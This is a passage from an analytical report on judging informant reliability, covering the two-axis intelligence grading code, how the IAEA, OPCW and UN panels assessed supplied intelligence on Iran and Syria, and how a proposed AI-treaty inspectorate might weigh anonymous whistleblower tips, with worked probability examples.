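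The researchers compared mirrored grades (A5 with E1, A3 with C1, and C5 with E3) to find out whether the letter or the number mattered more.

| Question about the information | Analysts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it to be accurate? | The number weighed more in one pair, E1 against A5 | No clear difference |
| How informative would it be? | No clear difference | No clear difference |
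| How likely would you be to use it? | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| How trustworthy would it be? | The letter weighed more in all three pairs | The letter weighed more in two of the three pairs |

On average, the analysts thought A5 information more trustworthy than E1 information but less likely to be accurate. The accuracy difference was small and appeared in only one pair, so it may be due to chance. The finding that the letter mattered more for trustworthiness is firmer, because it appeared in both groups. The researchers had asked about the trustworthiness of the information, not the source, so a manager who asks an analyst whether a report is "trustworthy" may learn mostly what the analyst thinks of the source.

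The accuracy rating was also the most consistent predictor of whether people would use the information. It predicted their answers in both groups for all four grades that everyone saw.

Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's captains may have given the number more weight because they were judging plausible reports of an attack, not codes alone. If so, an experiment without reports may be a poor guide to how analysts read real reports.

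It is harder to say how consistently people read conflicting grades, because the answer depends on how researchers score a change of mind. The 2023 method tended to produce smaller errors for pairs of answers near 0 or 100. A1 and E5 attract such answers, which gave the matched grades an advantage. Kelly and colleagues used a new method that mildly penalises extreme answers instead. With it, the analysts were most consistent on partly conflicting grades such as A3, less so on A5 and E1, and least consistent on A1 and E5. The non-experts were also most consistent on the partly conflicting grades, but the difference was clear only against A5 and E1. When the researchers rescored the 2023 data, the matched grades' advantage disappeared there too.

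The new method may favour middling answers, so a fairer comparison is between C3, A5 and E1, which should all attract such answers. In the 2023 data, the average error was 0.16 for C3, whose letter and number agree, compared with 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, whose letters and numbers conflict. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was too large to attribute to chance. Conflicting grades may therefore be somewhat harder to read consistently, but the evidence is weak.

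Analysts who were inconsistent on one kind of grade tended to be inconsistent on the others, so some of the variation comes from the analysts rather than the code. Mandel and Irwin suggested in 2024 that averaging several people's separate assessments might reduce this variation, though it would not correct a mistake they all made.

Kelly and colleagues also question whether officers should treat the two scales as independent. They compare the rule with American guidance that analysts should judge a probability and their confidence in it independently, although someone who puts the chance of an event at 99% can hardly have low confidence in that estimate. The comparison seems fair, since a source's record is evidence about his latest report.

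None of these experiments could show whether anyone read a grade correctly, because the codes were not attached to real reports. A direct test would be to count how many old B2 reports turned out to be true.

### Splitting the witness into parts

The French services grade "quality" and "content", which Tucker describes as similar but not identical to the two NATO scales. Some researchers would change what the officer grades. In 2023 and 2024, Icard proposed a grid that classes the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false, with a description for each of the nine combinations. A double agent who passes true but unimportant information to gain trust would be a dishonest source with true content. The grid has no obvious place for an anonymous stranger whose honesty nobody can judge. Kelly and colleagues want to see Icard's proposals tested against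 the code.

David Schum and his colleagues divided the assessment of a witness into more parts, two for competence and three for credibility. *Assessing the Believability of Evidence* argues that judging a human witness requires different questions from judging an image or an intercepted signal, whereas the naval code uses the same letters for all three. The table applies the five parts to an invented insider who reports a secret training run.

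| Part | Question | How his report could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competence: access | Was he in a position to find out? | He works in another building and heard it at lunch |
| Competence: understanding | Could he make sense of what he saw? | He can't tell training a model from running one for customers |
| Credibility: truthfulness | Does he believe what he is saying? | He wants to hurt his employer |
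| Credibility: objectivity | Did he base his belief on the evidence, or on what he expected or wanted? | He distrusts the owner and takes every locked door as proof |
| Credibility: quality of observation | How good were his senses and the conditions? | He read a label on a crate from across a dark yard |

Each problem needs a different remedy. Employment records might settle the question about access, and an engineer could test his understanding in a short conversation, but neither would reveal a grudge. An officer who sees only a C for this man does not know which problem to address first.

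Tucker would leave out understanding, because people can pass on information that they neither understand nor believe. This is true of a courier or a clerk who copies a document, but the argument is less convincing for a witness who has to interpret what he saw. If the insider says the company is "training" a model, he is drawing a conclusion, and its value depends on whether he knows what training looks like.

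Tucker also warns that other factors may affect only one particular report, so no list of this kind can be complete.

### What doubt about access does to a report

Suppose, with invented figures, that an insider with access would have an 80% chance of reporting a secret training run if it existed and a 2% chance if it did not. His report would then have a likelihood ratio of 40. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that he has no access, in which case he would have a 10% chance of telling the same story whether or not the run exists.

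If the run exists, the probability of his report is half of 0.8 plus half of 0.1, or 0.45. If it does not, the probability is half of 0.02 plus half of 0.1, or 0.06. The ratio is only 7.5. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of doubt, starting from a 2% probability that the run exists.

| Chance that he has no access | Probability of the report if the run exists | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the run afterwards |
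|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 | 45% |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.028 | 26 | 35% |
| 25% | 0.625 | 0.04 | 15.6 | 24% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.06 | 7.5 | 13% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 2% |

Even a 10% doubt about an insider's access removes about a third of the report's force, because an insider without access is five times as likely to make a false report as one with access. More evidence of honesty helps little. If the inspectors had a 50% doubt about his access, halving the chance that an insider with access would make a false report, from 0.02 to 0.01, would raise the ratio only from 7.5 to about 8.2. Halving the doubt about his access to 25% instead would raise it to 15.6.

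The report should also make the inspectors more doubtful that the insider has access. With a 2% starting estimate of a secret run, people with access will seldom have one to report, while people without access will tell the story at the same rate whether or not there is one. On these figures, the chance that he has no access rises from 50% to 74% once he has spoken. Checking his job would therefore be a sensible first step, before anyone looks into his motives.

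### The case for keeping the grade

Listing Schum's five parts in a report can endanger the source. If the report says that he works in another building and heard the story at lunch, his employer may be able to identify him. The Admiralty chose letters partly to avoid this risk, and a two-character grade still fits into any message, form or database.

The grade is also familiar to NATO forces and many police services, and people learn the basic idea quickly. Only 13% of the non-experts in the Kelly experiment had seen the scales before, but the non-experts rated information higher when the letter or number was better, as the analysts did. This result slightly overstates how easily people learn the scales, because the researchers had explained them and excluded anyone who twice failed a simple question about them.

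Speed matters to a patrol or a busy police desk, and the Army found in the 1960s that officers had no time for a longer procedure. But officers can use the grade to avoid thinking about a report. Joseph and Corkill, in *Information Evaluation*, describe a concern that evaluation is often cursory and lacks intellectual rigour. When it is, the grade records the officer's first impression, which the reader may mistake for the result of a check.

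The proposed replacements also have problems. A service can check numerical probabilities only if it learns what was true, and often it never does. Schum's questions take time and may have no answers when the source is anonymous. Kelly and colleagues call for experiments that compare the code's reliability and usefulness with those of the alternatives. Until someone runs them, a service has reason to keep the grade for sorting its daily reports and to ask for a fuller account of access, motive and observation when a major judgement depends on one source.

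## International bodies weighing supplied intelligence, 2003 to 2026

An analyst can ask the handler about a source's access or motive, but an international body has to ask the government that supplied the report, and that government may refuse to answer. UN inspectors in Iraq could often test a tip by visiting the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a harder task in Iran, because much of the intelligence it received concerned work that had supposedly stopped in 2003, and Iran could delay or refuse its visits.

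### Documents that Iran could not keep

In 2005 the IAEA learned of a collection of documents from a member state it did not name. The collection came to more than a thousand pages and included letters, reports, engineering drawings and videos. It described Iranian work on a uranium compound nicknamed green salt, tests of high explosives, and changes to the nose of the Shahab 3 missile to carry a new payload.

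ElBaradei (2008), the agency's director general, told its board in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* that the agency had received much of this material only in electronic form and had no authority to give Iran copies. He added that the investigation would clearly benefit from the release of those documents that would not help anyone build a bomb. According to Iran's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, the United States had refused permission, so Iranian officials received a list of the documents and could see them only in electronic form.

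In May 2008 Iran replied with a 117-page assessment. It accepted that some of the people, places and organisations in the documents were real, but focused on faults of form and format and dismissed the documents as forged. The accurate names were weak evidence that the documents were genuine, because a competent forger would also use real names. The agency learned little about the alleged work from Iran's reply, but an innocent state would have struggled to do much better, because its experts could not examine copies of the files and it would have no records of work that never happened.

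Governments have good reasons to withhold such evidence. A document may reveal who copied it, and an accused state that knows exactly what the inspectors have can prepare its answers or clean up the site. In February 2012 the agency first asked to visit a particular building at the Parchin military complex. Iran then altered the building, demolished five others nearby and scraped the ground over a wide area.

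### Why the agency found the information credible

The IAEA explained in an annex to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) why it judged the information to be "overall, credible". The documents were technically complex, consistent with one another and showed work progressing over time. More than ten member states had supplied other material, such as financial records and details of individuals' travel. The agency had also used satellite images, published research and its own inspections, and had interviewed people involved, including a member of the smuggling network that had helped Iran enrich uranium. All these sources agreed on technical content, names and dates.

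The agency had questioned the supplying state about its forensic tests of the documents and its underlying sources. The annex does not include the answers, so its readers had to trust both the supplier and the agency's opinion of it.

Some of these governments may have been repeating the same source, and a skilled forger would also aim for consistency. The agency's own findings were stronger evidence, but they often did not confirm the main allegation. For example, it established by three routes, including an interview with the man himself, that a foreign weapons expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly to help make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives. His presence made it more plausible that he had helped with bomb research, as alleged, but did not prove it.

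The annex described its limits more openly than the American estimate that had called Curveball "credible". It acknowledged that the agency knew less about the period after 2003, and often stated whether an allegation came from one state or several.

### The case for forgery

Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer and former IAEA director, criticised the annex in an article that SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, republished. He accepted that Iran had once had a weapons programme and suspected that it might still have one. However, all but three items in the annex were undated or concerned events before 2004. Two of the three came from unnamed member states, so nobody outside the agency could judge the sources.

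The third was an alleged project, begun in about 2006, to develop a device that produces a burst of neutrons to start a nuclear explosion. In 2009 the agency had received a two-page document describing the same work. ElBaradei rejected it because it had no date, markings, clear source or chain of custody (a record of everyone who has handled it). It also contained errors of style that suggested the author was not a native Farsi speaker. Kelley recalled similar faults in papers about Iraq that the agency had exposed as forgeries in 1995. He thought ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, should have mentioned these doubts or explained why he had overcome them.

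Other critics attacked the older documents. According to Truthout, the drawings showed a missile nose that Iran had already abandoned for a better shape, which it flight-tested in mid-2004. An outsider working from old information could have made this mistake. But the documents dated from 2002 and 2003, and a secret team might have kept working with the older missile.

Common Dreams (2008) described a dispute over a letter with handwritten notes, after a second copy turned up without them. Critics suspected that somebody had added the notes. Agency officials replied that the company, Kimia Maadan, could have circulated several copies among its staff. Either explanation would account for the clean copy, so it did little to settle the dispute.

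A document can also be authentic and still mislead. A court case drew attention to a CIA operation that gave Iranian scientists misleading nuclear designs. The law professor Dan Joyner, quoted by the University of Alabama School of Law, thought it showed the danger of relying on evidence from Iran's adversaries. If inspectors found such a design in an Iranian laboratory, tests on the paper would not reveal that the CIA had supplied it.

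### What the agency could check by 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed to answer the IAEA's questions and admit inspectors to certain places. The agency's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports the results.

| Supplied information | What the agency did | Assessment in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops had made model parts for the new missile payload | Visited two and watched videos of three | They were the workshops in the documents, with matching capabilities |
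| Iran had installed a large chamber for explosives tests at Parchin in 2000 | Bought satellite images, visited once and analysed samples | Images supported the presence of a large cylinder in 2000, but it was not in the building in 2015 |
| Iran had tested an explosives system in 2003 "in the region of Marivan" | Compared the details with the foreign expert's publications | The details matched, but "Marivan" was the name of the test site |
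| Iran had planned a secret supply of uranium salts | Visited a uranium mine and studied the process design | The design was flawed and worse than what Iran already had |
| Iran had worked on a neutron source | Questioned Iran, which denied it, and visited a research institution | One of the indicators was weaker than the agency had thought |

The workshops' existence proved that whoever wrote the documents knew about real Iranian workshops, but not that anyone there had made parts for a warhead. As with the informants' tips in American courts, the agency had confirmed only the details surrounding the allegation.

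Iran said that the building at Parchin had always stored chemicals for making explosives. Inspectors' samples contained none of the explosive compounds or ingredients that would have indicated long-term storage. This counted against Iran's explanation, but ruling out one innocent use did not prove that the building had held a test chamber. Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011) reported that Vyacheslav Danilenko, the scientist whom the press identified as the foreign expert, had denied any part in building such a chamber.

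The agency could learn almost nothing from the absence of the cylindrical chamber. In an example with invented figures, if there was a 50% chance that the building had once held the chamber, and a 95% chance that Iran would have removed it before letting inspectors in, then finding no chamber would reduce the probability that it had been there only from 50% to about 49%.

The correction about Marivan shows how easily a supplied report can be wrong without any deception. The agency had mistaken the name of a test site for the name of a region, and inspectors who followed the 2011 wording could have searched the wrong part of the country.

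The agency concluded that Iran had coordinated work relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued later. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009. This partly supported both sides, since the agency upheld the main allegation about the past but gave little support to fears of an active programme.

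### The archive and the soil samples

In early 2018 Israeli agents removed part of an Iranian nuclear archive from a warehouse outside Tehran. Tobey writes in *Iran's Secret Nuclear Documents* that they took about 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files, roughly a fifth of what Iran had stored there. Israel later gave all of this material to the IAEA.

Tobey was one of several Harvard scholars who examined samples of the documents in Israel. They had different views on Iran's programme but agreed that the documents confirmed that Iran had decided in the late 1990s to build nuclear weapons and test one underground. Israel had chosen what to show them, which limits the value of their agreement. The IAEA was better placed to judge the documents, because a forger would have struggled to keep so many consistent with one another and with facts the agency already knew.

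In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said publicly that a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, was a secret nuclear store. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took environmental samples there in 2019, and at Varamin and the site called "Marivan" in 2020. It found particles of man-made uranium at all three places (IAEA, 2025).

Unlike everything the agency had received on paper, the uranium particles in these samples were evidence that did not depend on an informant's honesty. The agency could discuss its own laboratory results with Iran without exposing anyone, and it also gave Iran the detailed information behind its questions. Inspectors who can turn a tip into physical evidence therefore largely avoid the problem of secrecy, although the particles alone could not show who had brought the uranium or why.

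The IAEA's report of 31 May 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, described Iran's explanations as not technically credible. The agency judged that the sites at Varamin, "Marivan" and Lavisan-Shian had belonged to an undeclared programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Jerusalem Post reported that the agency also concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or equipment from this programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, and that nobody outside Iran knew where it was now.

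The agency also revised its view of an older discrepancy. In 2011 its inspectors measured 19.8 kg less uranium at a Tehran laboratory than the 270.7 kg Iran had declared. The 2015 assessment attributed the difference to measurement uncertainties. In 2025 the agency linked missing nuclear material to the undeclared sites for the first time, as the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) pointed out. Iran's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* replied that no credible evidence showed that the outstanding questions posed any proliferation risk.

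### Iran without inspections, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them. By November 2026 the IAEA had been unable for almost a year and a half to verify 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. It also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*).

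Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the United States was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). This refusal is weaker evidence of concealment than it would have been in peacetime, because Iran, like Iraq before it, has reason to fear that inspectors' findings would help an attacker choose targets.

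Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. A reward may persuade an insider to speak, but it also attracts people who make things up. If, with a reward on offer, the chance of receiving a report were 80% when a suspicion was true and 20% when it was false, a report would raise the probability that the suspicion was true from 2% to only about 8%, compared with 29% in the earlier example of the insider. The agency would normally visit the site to learn more, but it cannot do so at present.

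### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its Fact-Finding Mission began investigating alleged attacks in Syria in 2014, and in 2018 member states told the OPCW to identify the attackers as well. Its teams decide whether there are "reasonable grounds" for a conclusion, a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

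After a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, investigators could not safely visit the town. They interviewed witnesses in a neighbouring country and received samples that other people had collected, so they had to trust those people about where the samples came from. The Syrian government then supplied samples that also contained sarin. These corroborated the use of sarin better than more samples from the government's opponents would have, although they did not show who had released it.

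The OPCW keeps witnesses' names secret and compares their accounts with samples, medical records and videos. Non-governmental groups, some sympathetic to the opposition, helped it find many of the witnesses. Syria could read the OPCW's conclusions and offer its own witnesses, but it could not check whether two anonymous witnesses knew each other.

In April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, near Damascus. Inspectors reached the site two weeks later and took their own samples, but residents had already buried the dead. Some witnesses described a chemical attack, while some hospital staff said the patients had suffered from smoke and dust. Witnesses who spoke in Damascus were within reach of the accused government. In March 2019 the inspectors found reasonable grounds to conclude that somebody had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine.

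Two former inspectors disputed this. An engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, leaked in May 2019, concluded that two gas cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan objected that the OPCW had left out important doubts, including toxicologists' opinion that the symptoms did not fit chlorine. The OPCW replied in 2020 that both men lacked the full evidence because much of the analysis was done after their involvement ended. But its inquiry concerned the leak and did not publish the rival technical analyses for comparison.

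In January 2023 the OPCW's second team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. It had considered whether somebody had staged the scene and rejected that explanation. Its findings are therefore stronger evidence of how the cylinders got there than the 2019 report. If the 2019 investigators had addressed staging directly, they might have prevented some of the suspicion, since outsiders who cannot see the witnesses' statements have to rely heavily on the investigators' reasoning.

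### UN sanctions panels

The United Nations uses small panels of experts to investigate who is breaking Security Council sanctions. The panels cannot compel anyone to answer, and governments supply much of their information. In 2006 a Security Council working group recommended that panels rely on authenticated documents and the experts' own observations, and that they seek corroboration from independent sources when they cannot. The panel covering the Democratic Republic of the Congo has aimed for at least three such sources.

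A panel can check a captured rifle's serial number with the manufacturer, or compare a ship's papers with its recorded movements. But it usually has to take a government's word for an intercepted telephone call, and may not find out whether several governments got the intercept from the same ally.

Panels are also supposed to let people, companies and states respond before a report names them, where possible. This works best with commercial records, because a panel can ask a company about an invoice without revealing who supplied it. An informant's account of a private meeting is harder to put to the accused, since even the date may identify the informant. The panel may then have to drop the allegation or publish it without giving the accused a proper chance to answer. A company's silence proves little, because lawyers may advise even innocent clients not to reply.

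## What an AI inspectorate without handlers could use, 2025 to 2026

In December 2026, no international body had the power to inspect AI development. The United Nations had a scientific panel on AI and a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country had a voice. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks that includes independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify those risks (Xinhua,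 *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The detailed plans come from researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 calculations, a limit that several well-known models had already passed. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored building. A technical body would collect reports from governments and from individuals, who could stay anonymous.

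An Executive Council could order an inspection based on "credible information" about a suspected site. The host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would face more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

The article on inspections leaves the council to decide what counts as credible. The council would act by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve searches of property, files and computers. A judge could apply the same standard of evidence to every country.

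The draft treaty could also deter informants. It would require the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but also to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it received, unfiltered. The article does not explain how the body could do both. A Chinese engineer who reported a Chinese laboratory might find that the tip had gone straight to Beijing. Other countries would have the same innocent reason to refuse access that Iraq had in the 1990s, because inspectors' findings would go to two major military powers.

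Scher lists 28 ways to check a ban on AI research and judges that whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering would be straightforward to introduce. Methods for checking what chips are doing need much more development and would miss small projects. About half of the innovations behind two leading models needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small. Evidence of forbidden research may therefore have to come from people.

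Researchers disagree about how well that would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought whistleblower programmes and interviews were likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, want more research and testing before the two countries settle on practical arrangements.

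### Leaving espionage to states

Baker and colleagues would let the inspectorate hear whistleblowers and interview employees, but would leave spying to governments. They point out that states have spent decades or longer building their intelligence services, and that the IAEA has often learned of violations from those services rather than on its own. States already face espionage from one another, but authorising an international agency to spy would create new risks for them. The spying allegations against UNSCOM support this concern about new risks.

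In this scheme, countries with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. A third country might trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, because each would want to catch any violation by the other. This is a good reason to expect that somebody will look for violations, but it offers little protection against false accusations. A government eager to catch its rival may believe a bad source too readily, or may gain from the accusation even if it is false. The inspectorate would still have to judge a report from someone it could not meet.

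### Who might come forward

Large AI projects have had many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Witnesses can report different things depending on their jobs. Staff who manage a declared data centre might notice a project missing from its records. Builders, suppliers and accountants would know about a secret data centre, but an electrician who helped build it probably couldn't say what its chips were doing.

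Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one reports it is about 64% with 50 such people and about 10% with five. A government could keep the number down by choosing a small, loyal group, or by giving the work to AI systems. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Inspectors should then treat a lack of reports as weaker evidence of compliance.

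The best data on the people who do speak come from other industries. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 cases, dating from 1978 to 2020, from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, a range that allows for cases with missing information.

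At least 87% seemed to have moral motives and at least 33% seemed to hold a grudge, so at least a fifth seemed to have both. An official who dismissed every informant with a grudge would have turned away a third of these people, all of whom had exposed real wrongdoing.

But every case in the sample was a success, so the sample cannot show how common false tips are. If 100 insiders sent tips and 27 were right, while 100 outsiders sent tips and 3 were right, insiders would account for 90% of the successes even though 73% of their tips were wrong. The figure for anonymity is also doubtful, because lists of famous whistleblowers probably leave out many who stayed anonymous.

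The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, gives some idea of the workload. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. In its 2024 financial year it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, Beri and Baker report. The number of awards doesn't show how many tips were true, because a true tip may not lead to a penalty, and an award may be for a tip from an earlier year. Critics estimate that 30 to 50 staff sift the tips, or roughly 500 to 800 tips per person.

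Rewards may attract more false tips. Beri and Baker reply that the concern is how often false tips lead to penalties, not how many people send them. An AI inspectorate with a yearly limit on inspections would have less room for error, because a false tip that led to an inspection would use up part of that limit even if no penalty followed. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for independently confirmed allegations. This should discourage fabricators, though not people who are honestly mistaken.

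### A verdict on each method

The last column of the table lists researchers who have proposed the method for AI agreements. "Inference" means the verdict is based on the method's record in intelligence work, policing or arms inspections.

| Method | Verdict | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-axis grade | Usable if adapted | It is quick and good for sorting tips, but someone who writes once will always get an F. Inspectors should add a line on how he knows. | Inference |
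| Separate validation staff | Usable if adapted | Interviewers may become attached to their informants, as handlers do. A small body could have one colleague check another's cases. | Inference |
| Known-fact tests against declarations | Usable if adapted | The inspectorate would hold confidential details that outsiders should not know. The accused government would know them too. | Baker and colleagues propose similar checks; the limit is an inference |
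| Chip records and power use | Usable if adapted | They do not depend on an informant's honesty, but inspectors need access to the site and better technology. | Baker and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart |
| Source descriptors | Usable as they are | They require only that inspectors write down what they know about a source and what nobody has checked. | Inference |
| Interviews | Usable if adapted | Inspectors would have to see employees without a government minder. | Baker and colleagues; Scher; the condition is an inference |
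| Polygraph | Better left out | A government could train its employees to pass, and the test might frighten off honest informants. | Inference; Scher would use it |
| Competing hypotheses | Usable if adapted | Listing explanations in a matrix leaves a record for others to check. Counting inconsistencies is too crude. | Inference |
| Rising thresholds for action | Usable as they are | Inspectors can respond to weak evidence with a question and save inspections for stronger evidence. | Baker and colleagues propose the steps; tying them to probabilities is an inference |
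| Vetting a government's secret source | Dependent on a state | Only the service that runs him can meet him, test him and read his file. | Inference |

An inspectorate would need to find substitutes for much of what a handler does. It could give each anonymous informant a code name and a password, so that he could answer questions later and gradually build a record. Baker and colleagues propose regular visits by employees to an office that the inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had talked. There, an employee could privately compare the company's declarations with what he knew about its work.

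The company might leave out important employees or send impostors. The inspectors could check the visitors' publications and whether they knew what their jobs required, and some visitors might report the deception themselves. The draft treaty's arrangement is weaker, since American and Chinese officials would interview researchers but the researcher's own government could supervise. This is meant to prevent misconduct, but a researcher with something to report might say no more than Iraqi scientists did with a minder in the room.

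An inspectorate can test a source with questions about what a government has declared, such as how many racks of chips stand in a particular hall. A hoaxer would struggle to answer, and so would a rival government, unless it had stolen the declaration. The accused government wrote the declaration, so it could coach an employee to answer perfectly. It would seldom want to accuse itself, but it might plant a false tip to waste an inspection, embarrass the inspectorate or learn how the inspectorate reacts.

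Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could classify what chips are doing from power use and similar measurements alone when a government is trying to hide something, though temporary access to the code would help. A site might also have hidden cables or an unmetered generator. But while AI has made it easy to forge a contract or a set of emails, it is much harder to make the forgeries match the electricity a site used and the chips it received.

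Scher argues that even an unreliable lie detector could prompt further investigation. But a government could prepare its employees for the test, so inspectors would do better to ask them about deliveries and repairs that they could check.

Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps for handling ambiguous evidence. The inspectorate would first ask for clarification, then concentrate its checks on the suspicious site, and finally ask to examine records that would normally stay private. In an emergency, it could demand that the owner switch off some or all of the chips while it investigated. The milder steps are valuable because governments may be reluctant to take the strongest one. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in a member country, but according to Scher, none has ever done so.

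### An anonymous engineer's tip

The case below is invented, as are the thresholds, which an agreement might set lower where the possible harm was greater.

| Probability of a violation | What the inspectorate may do |
|---|---|
| Above 5% | Question the informant and search its own records |
| Above 20% | Ask the operator or government for an explanation |
| Above 50% | Request an inspection |
| Above 95%, with physical evidence | Report a violation |

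A government has declared that a data centre only runs existing models for customers. In June the inspectorate receives an anonymous message from someone who says he is a network engineer there. He claims one hall has been training a large new model since April. The inspectors save the original wording, grade the message F6 and give the writer a code name. Before the message arrived, they had put the chance of a secret training run at 2%. Anyone can send an anonymous message, so they give this one a likelihood ratio of only 5, which raises the probability to about 9%.

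They first ask how he knows, and he replies that he saw the name of the training job on a screen while repairing a connection. If he had guessed from the hall's electricity use, the electricity log would not independently confirm his claim, because it would be the same evidence he had relied on.

The inspectors then ask five questions taken from the confidential declaration, and he answers four correctly. They estimate that insiders send 90% of true tips and 25% of false ones. They also estimate that an insider would do this well 80% of the time and an outsider 5%. His answers are therefore about three times as likely if the tip is true as if it is false, which raises the probability that it is true to about 23%.

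Before contacting the operator, the inspectors list the other explanations. The engineer may have misread the name of a permitted job. He may want to hurt his employer, or a rival government may have recruited him. His correct answers make a hoax by an outsider less likely, but they don't make any of these explanations less likely.

The electricity log shows that the hall has used a steady amount of power, day and night, for eight weeks. Customers usually send fewer requests at night, but some run large jobs around the clock, so the inspectors give the log a ratio of only 2. The probability is now about 38%.

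The inspectors ask the operator to explain what this hall and three others have been doing, so that the question does not point to the engineer. The operator says a customer was processing an archive of documents, and sends a contract. The contract looks genuine, but the job it describes would have needed only a fifth of the chip time implied by the electricity log. The inspectors think a site with a secret run would fail to account for its chip time 80% of the time, and an honest site 20% of the time. Because this failure is four times as likely at a site with a secret run, they raise the probability of one to about 71%, which is enough to request an inspection.

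The last step depends on how well honest companies keep records, something inspectors misjudged in Iraq. If half of honest sites fail the same check, the ratio falls to 1.6 and the probability to just under 50%. The inspectorate should therefore measure how often ordinary sites fail before it needs the figure.

The internal file describes the source as an unidentified person with unknown motives who answered four of five questions correctly and says he saw the job's name himself. The inspectors would prefer to keep even this description from the council if the accused government is a member. But a council that saw only the electricity log and the missing chip time would arrive at about 14%, because the tip and the engineer's answers account for most of the rise to 71%. An independent judge could read the whole file and tell the council whether the evidence was strong enough, without revealing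 the engineer's role.

### The same allegation from a rival state

Suppose instead that no engineer has written, but a rival government says a reliable source with direct access told it about secret training in the same hall. It refuses to identify the source or let the inspectors question him.

The inspectors cannot tell whether he saw the training job or only heard about it. They could ask the rival to pass on their five questions, but correct answers might come from the rival's own spies, who may have stolen the declaration. The electricity use is also weaker evidence than before, because the rival may have used heat-detecting satellites to choose the site. The table compares the two cases.

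| Evidence | Ratio, engineer's tip | Probability afterwards | Ratio, rival's tip | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The allegation | 5 | 9% | 2 | 4% |
| Answers to the five questions | 3 | 23% | 1 | 4% |
| Steady electricity use | 2 | 38% | 1.2 | 5% |
| Unexplained chip time | 4 | 71% | 4 | 16% |

After the first three rows, the inspectors have no grounds for a special request to the operator, but they can include the hall in their next routine check. If they find the same gap in the chip time then, the probability reaches only 16%, well below the threshold for an inspection.

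The rival could strengthen its case without identifying its source by stating whether its officers had met him, whether he saw the job himself, and whether another country's service had supplied the report. The inspectors would have to take its word for the answers, but a government that had put them in writing would have more to lose if they proved false. The inspectors should record any refusal to answer in the source descriptor, so that the council does not take "reliable" to mean that the inspectorate has checked the source.

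If the engineer and the rival both report the hall, the engineer may also be the rival's source, and the inspectors cannot ask the rival without revealing that they have a source too. The probability should stay at 71% unless details in the reports point to separate witnesses.

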